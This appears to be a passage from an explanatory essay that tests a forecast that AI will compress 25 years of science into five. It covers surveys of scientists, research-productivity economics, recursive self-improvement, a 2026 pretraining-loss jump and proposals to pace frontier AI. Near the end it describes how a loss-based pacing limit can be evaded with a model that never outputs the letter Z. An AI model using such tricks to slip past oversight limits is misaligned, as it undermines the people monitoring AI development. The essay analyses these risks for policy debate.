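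If a scientist works 45 hours a week, saving seven means doing the same work in 38, which is about 1.2 times as fast (45/38). A fivefold gain would mean saving 36 hours and doing the week's work in nine. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimates, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool has saved them. Even an exact figure would measure time rather than discoveries, since scientists could spend the saved hours on important or unimportant work.

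Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists in the same survey said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Some 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. We would expect this from the formula when AI speeds up thinking more than testing. It also complicates Weil's favourite image of AI as a metal detector for hypotheses. A metal detector helps if it shows people where not to dig, but these scientists seem to have more hypotheses to test than before.

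Checking takes up some of the saved time too. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers had not looked at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. The backlog may therefore be delaying a lot of progress, or very little if most of the hypotheses are plausible but worthless.

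The survey probably overstates how much scientists use AI, because the researchers recruited people through online panels, where heavy users may be overrepresented. But it is unlikely to have missed a fivefold gain. Google, which sells AI, also had little reason to play down the benefits.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a similar pattern among the company's own users. It analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and "speed up" could mean a 5% gain or a fivefold one.

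Scientists may not have caught up with what the models can do. Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, most of whom worked in the life and health sciences and were already familiar with AI. About 40% thought that models would be able to carry out whole research projects on their own by 2030. If they are right, the usage figures from 2026 will be a poor guide to 2030, though laboratories would still need robots or people to do the physical work.

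### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Weil's claim also needs a baseline, since 25 years' worth of scientific progress may take more work as scientists use up the easier discoveries. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth that research produced with the number of researchers, in areas including computer chips, crops and medicine. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement in chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, they found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

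If that trend continued, keeping today's pace for 25 years would take almost four times today's research effort by the end. To do the same science in five years, scientists would have to face the difficulties of the 2040s by 2030 while working five times as fast. The effective research effort, from people and AI together, would have to reach about 19 times today's level. This rough calculation assumes that difficulty depends on how much people have already discovered, and that economic growth is a fair measure of science, but it suggests that five times the effort would probably not be enough.

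Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, gives a reason for more optimism. In *The Third Magic* (2023), he argued that science has done best with things that follow simple laws, and that many important things, such as living cells and societies, may not. AI can find patterns in them that are too complicated for people to write down as a law, and use those patterns to make predictions. On this view, ideas have become harder to find partly because scientists have used one method for so long, and a new method could lead to many more, which would be a strong case for a golden age of science.

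Protein structure prediction fits Smith's argument well because AI made accurate predictions without anyone finding a simple law of folding. But the AI could learn from a large public collection of structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment, and few other parts of biology have anything like it. How scientists use AI also matters. Gamble reports that about half of the respondents to the Google survey said AI encouraged them towards safer projects in their own work, though most also said it made their field more ambitious. Safer projects may well produce more papers, but they are a poor way to find a new supply of ideas.

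### Weil's next company

Weil's startup, Warp Sciences, is partly an attempt to collect the experimental data that he said frontier models lacked in drug chemistry.

Once researchers have found a promising drug molecule, they often make hundreds or thousands of versions of it to improve its effect and reduce side effects. Stanciuc reports that drug companies have long sent this work to Chinese firms, which are cheaper and faster. Warp wants to do it in a fully automated laboratory in the United States, but will not look for new drugs itself. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves during experiments, and Warp will train its own models on the recordings. These could capture what published papers usually leave out, such as how a chemist handles a difficult reaction and what happens when it fails.

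The plan is a sensible response to the bottleneck because it would bring more of the physical work within AI's reach and so raise p in the formula. But at its launch, Warp had a team of about 20 and was still building the laboratory. If it succeeds, it will speed up one step in drug development, but clinical trials will still follow.

Weil has a financial interest in this diagnosis. Warp raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million, and its business depends on the idea that chemistry lacks data that Warp can supply. At OpenAI, his job gave him a reason to stress how much its models could already do. His October 2026 remark about missing data is still useful evidence, because he had mostly passed over this limit in earlier talks and because the remark agrees with what scientists told Google.

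## Does his argument depend on AI improving itself?

Weil's argument doesn't directly depend on AI improving itself. It depends on models continuing to get better, but people could make that happen with more chips and better training methods. Some other forecasts of very fast progress rely on AI taking over AI research, which could make progress much faster and raises safety questions that Weil's argument doesn't.

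### Three different claims

Cao Yuan, a former Google DeepMind scientist, distinguishes AI for science from automated AI research in Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026). In AI for science, people give a model a scientific question, while in automated AI research the question is about AI itself. For example, a model reads the code that trains another model, edits it to raise a setting, runs a test and uses the result to choose its next change.

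Cao uses "recursive self-improvement" for any system that keeps building on its last round of results, whatever the subject. AI companies usually use the term more narrowly, for a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee such a loop. Even if AI did most of the research, progress could slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

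Weil argued only that AI will help scientists. He opened his UCLA lecture, *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, by rejecting a future in which AI does all the work while people live on a basic income and write poetry. He called AI a power tool that scientists guide with their experience, intuition, judgment and taste. In *EP 15* he said that if a model can solve a problem in one go, the scientist should try a harder one. He did not discuss recursive self-improvement or its risks in the talks consulted.

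When Weil explained how OpenAI improves its models, he also described work done by people. He told the UCLA audience that the company's researchers build many internal models to test ideas, then combine the successful ideas in one large training run. But much of that work is programming, and Weil's favourite example of rapid change was AI taking over programming. If he was right about software, AI was already speeding up part of OpenAI's research while he was giving these talks.

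His forecast may therefore depend on automated AI research in a weaker way. He expected the trend in METR's measure of task length to continue, but if human researchers run short of easy improvements before 2030, AI may have to do more of the research just to keep it going.

### Larger forecasts than Weil's

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted a "compressed 21st century" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

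| | Amount of progress | Period | Cause | Limits the author admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | 25 years of science | Five years, to 2030 | Scientists using better models | Checking results, unconventional ideas, inventing new fields |
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology and medicine | 5–10 years after "powerful AI" arrives | Millions of AI copies working as expert researchers | Slow experiments, scarce data, complexity, human institutions, physical laws |
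| Altman | Ten years of research | Possibly a year, or even a month | AI that helps to build better AI | People must build the first robots in the usual way; controlling AI is unsolved |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology | A decade or less | AI research effort growing far faster than human effort | Physical experiments, equipment, ideas getting harder to find |

Weil's fivefold speed-up is the smallest of these forecasts. Amodei predicts a speed-up of about ten times, and Altman described one of between ten and 120 times as a possibility, not a prediction. Weil's forecast is also the easiest to test because it has an end date, whereas Amodei's period begins only when sufficiently powerful AI exists.

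Amodei's forecast is especially bold because it concerns biology, where experiments are slow. He assumes much more capable AI than Weil does, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can direct experiments as well as analyse them. But he rejects the idea that such an AI would improve itself and transform the world within days, since it would still have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish.

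Altman relies most on AI improving AI. He called the help AI already gave researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". MacAskill and Moorhouse think a feedback loop in software is plausible, but argue that existing trends in computing power and efficiency could bring very rapid progress without one.

OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. The Information reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected AI to match a research intern by September 2026 and a full researcher by March 2028. He announced these targets in October 2025, before Weil's UCLA lecture, but Weil did not use them there to support his forecast.

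It is unclear whether OpenAI met the first target. On 6 September 2026 the company published two pieces on recursive self-improvement. *Research acceleration* (Willison, 2026) describes one of them, an account of how coding agents had changed the daily work of OpenAI's researchers. Heavy use of agents doesn't show whether OpenAI met the target, because the target was about skill and "intern" is a loose standard. An AI could write code better than any intern and still be worse at noticing that an experiment had gone wrong.

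### When better AI speeds up AI research

Whether the loop gets faster depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Software efficiency is the capability a company gets from each unit of computing power. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does the research, so research speed rises in proportion to efficiency.

Each new doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the research now runs twice as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore the time for the previous one multiplied by:

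2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about four years at r = 1.2 and almost ten at r = 0.7. Even in the slower case, software becomes 32 times as efficient, so AI can be very useful to AI research without setting off an explosion. The formula leaves out new chips and extra human researchers, which would speed up progress in both cases.

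Nobody knows r well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Such estimates come mostly from research that people did, and r could change as AI takes over the work or as software approaches its limits.

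Better software also depends on better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, an AI that only invents better designs will be working on the smaller source of progress.

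A more serious objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need scarce computing power. A thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips can have a thousand times as many ideas, but they can't test them all. Laboratory science has the same kind of bottleneck, and Weil's description of researchers training model after model to test ideas suggests that AI research does too. On the other hand, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a good researcher can learn more from fewer tests.

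The evidence on this is mixed. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied data from four leading AI companies. Extra research labour could make up for a lack of computing power in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models.

Reports from inside the companies suggest that writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic said in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* (2026), argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain could still be much less than eightfold.

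The science Weil had in mind would feed back into AI more slowly. At UCLA, he hoped for better materials that would lead to more abundant energy. New materials could also make better chips, and cheaper power could run more of them. But people would have to turn the discoveries into working products, then build factories and power stations. A software improvement can go into the next training run, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Even if Weil is right about science, most of the resulting gains in chips and power for AI would probably come after 2030.

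### Did AI cause the jump of 2026?

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions.

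According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. These small differences matter because the model makes such a prediction for every token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

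The speed-up fits the idea that AI had begun to accelerate AI research, but it is also plausible that AI played a much smaller part. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power that it previously could not have used well. The loss would then fall steeply for a while even if AI had contributed little.

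The earlier part of the record supports this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss. "Seven times faster" is therefore a comparison with a period when pretraining had nearly stalled. The article also mentions a possible problem with how OpenAI adjusted for a change in how it splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself may have produced the shape of the curve, though the article's author doubts it. OpenAI used a small set of its own unpublished code for the test, so the figures provide little direct evidence about biology or physics.

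Loss also doesn't measure gains from the later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Weil could see models improve quickly in 2024 and 2025 while pretraining loss barely changed.

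Anthropic's progress sped up too, and the cause is just as hard to identify. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. Both companies may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that three of its four measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared.

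AI companies probably hold the best evidence on AI's contribution. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Pachocki expects AI's largest contribution to pretraining to come later. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms, discovered with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. Pachocki also expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace METR measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the pace should slow once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power. If the pace stayed fast well after that, it would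 be better evidence that AI was driving it.

### Should anyone slow this down?

Weil presented speed as a benefit. Delay harms people who are waiting for a treatment, and at UCLA he spoke of the lives that faster science would save through personalised medicine and cures for disease.

Many people in the AI industry think rapid progress is more dangerous when AI is building AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend.

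In November, Amodei proposed laws for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait is aimed at automated AI research, so a chemist could in principle use the new model during those months. It would still delay the later models that Weil is counting on. Waits of 90 days for four successive models could take up about a year of his five. The wait would also matter more if the loop sped up, since 90 days adds about a quarter to a one-year step but doubles a three-month step.

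Pachocki proposed instead that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but describe ways to get around it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would comply with any loss limit. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

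David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can pay for risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, and Amodei's motives are irrelevant to whether people could keep control of AI research that moves faster than they can follow.
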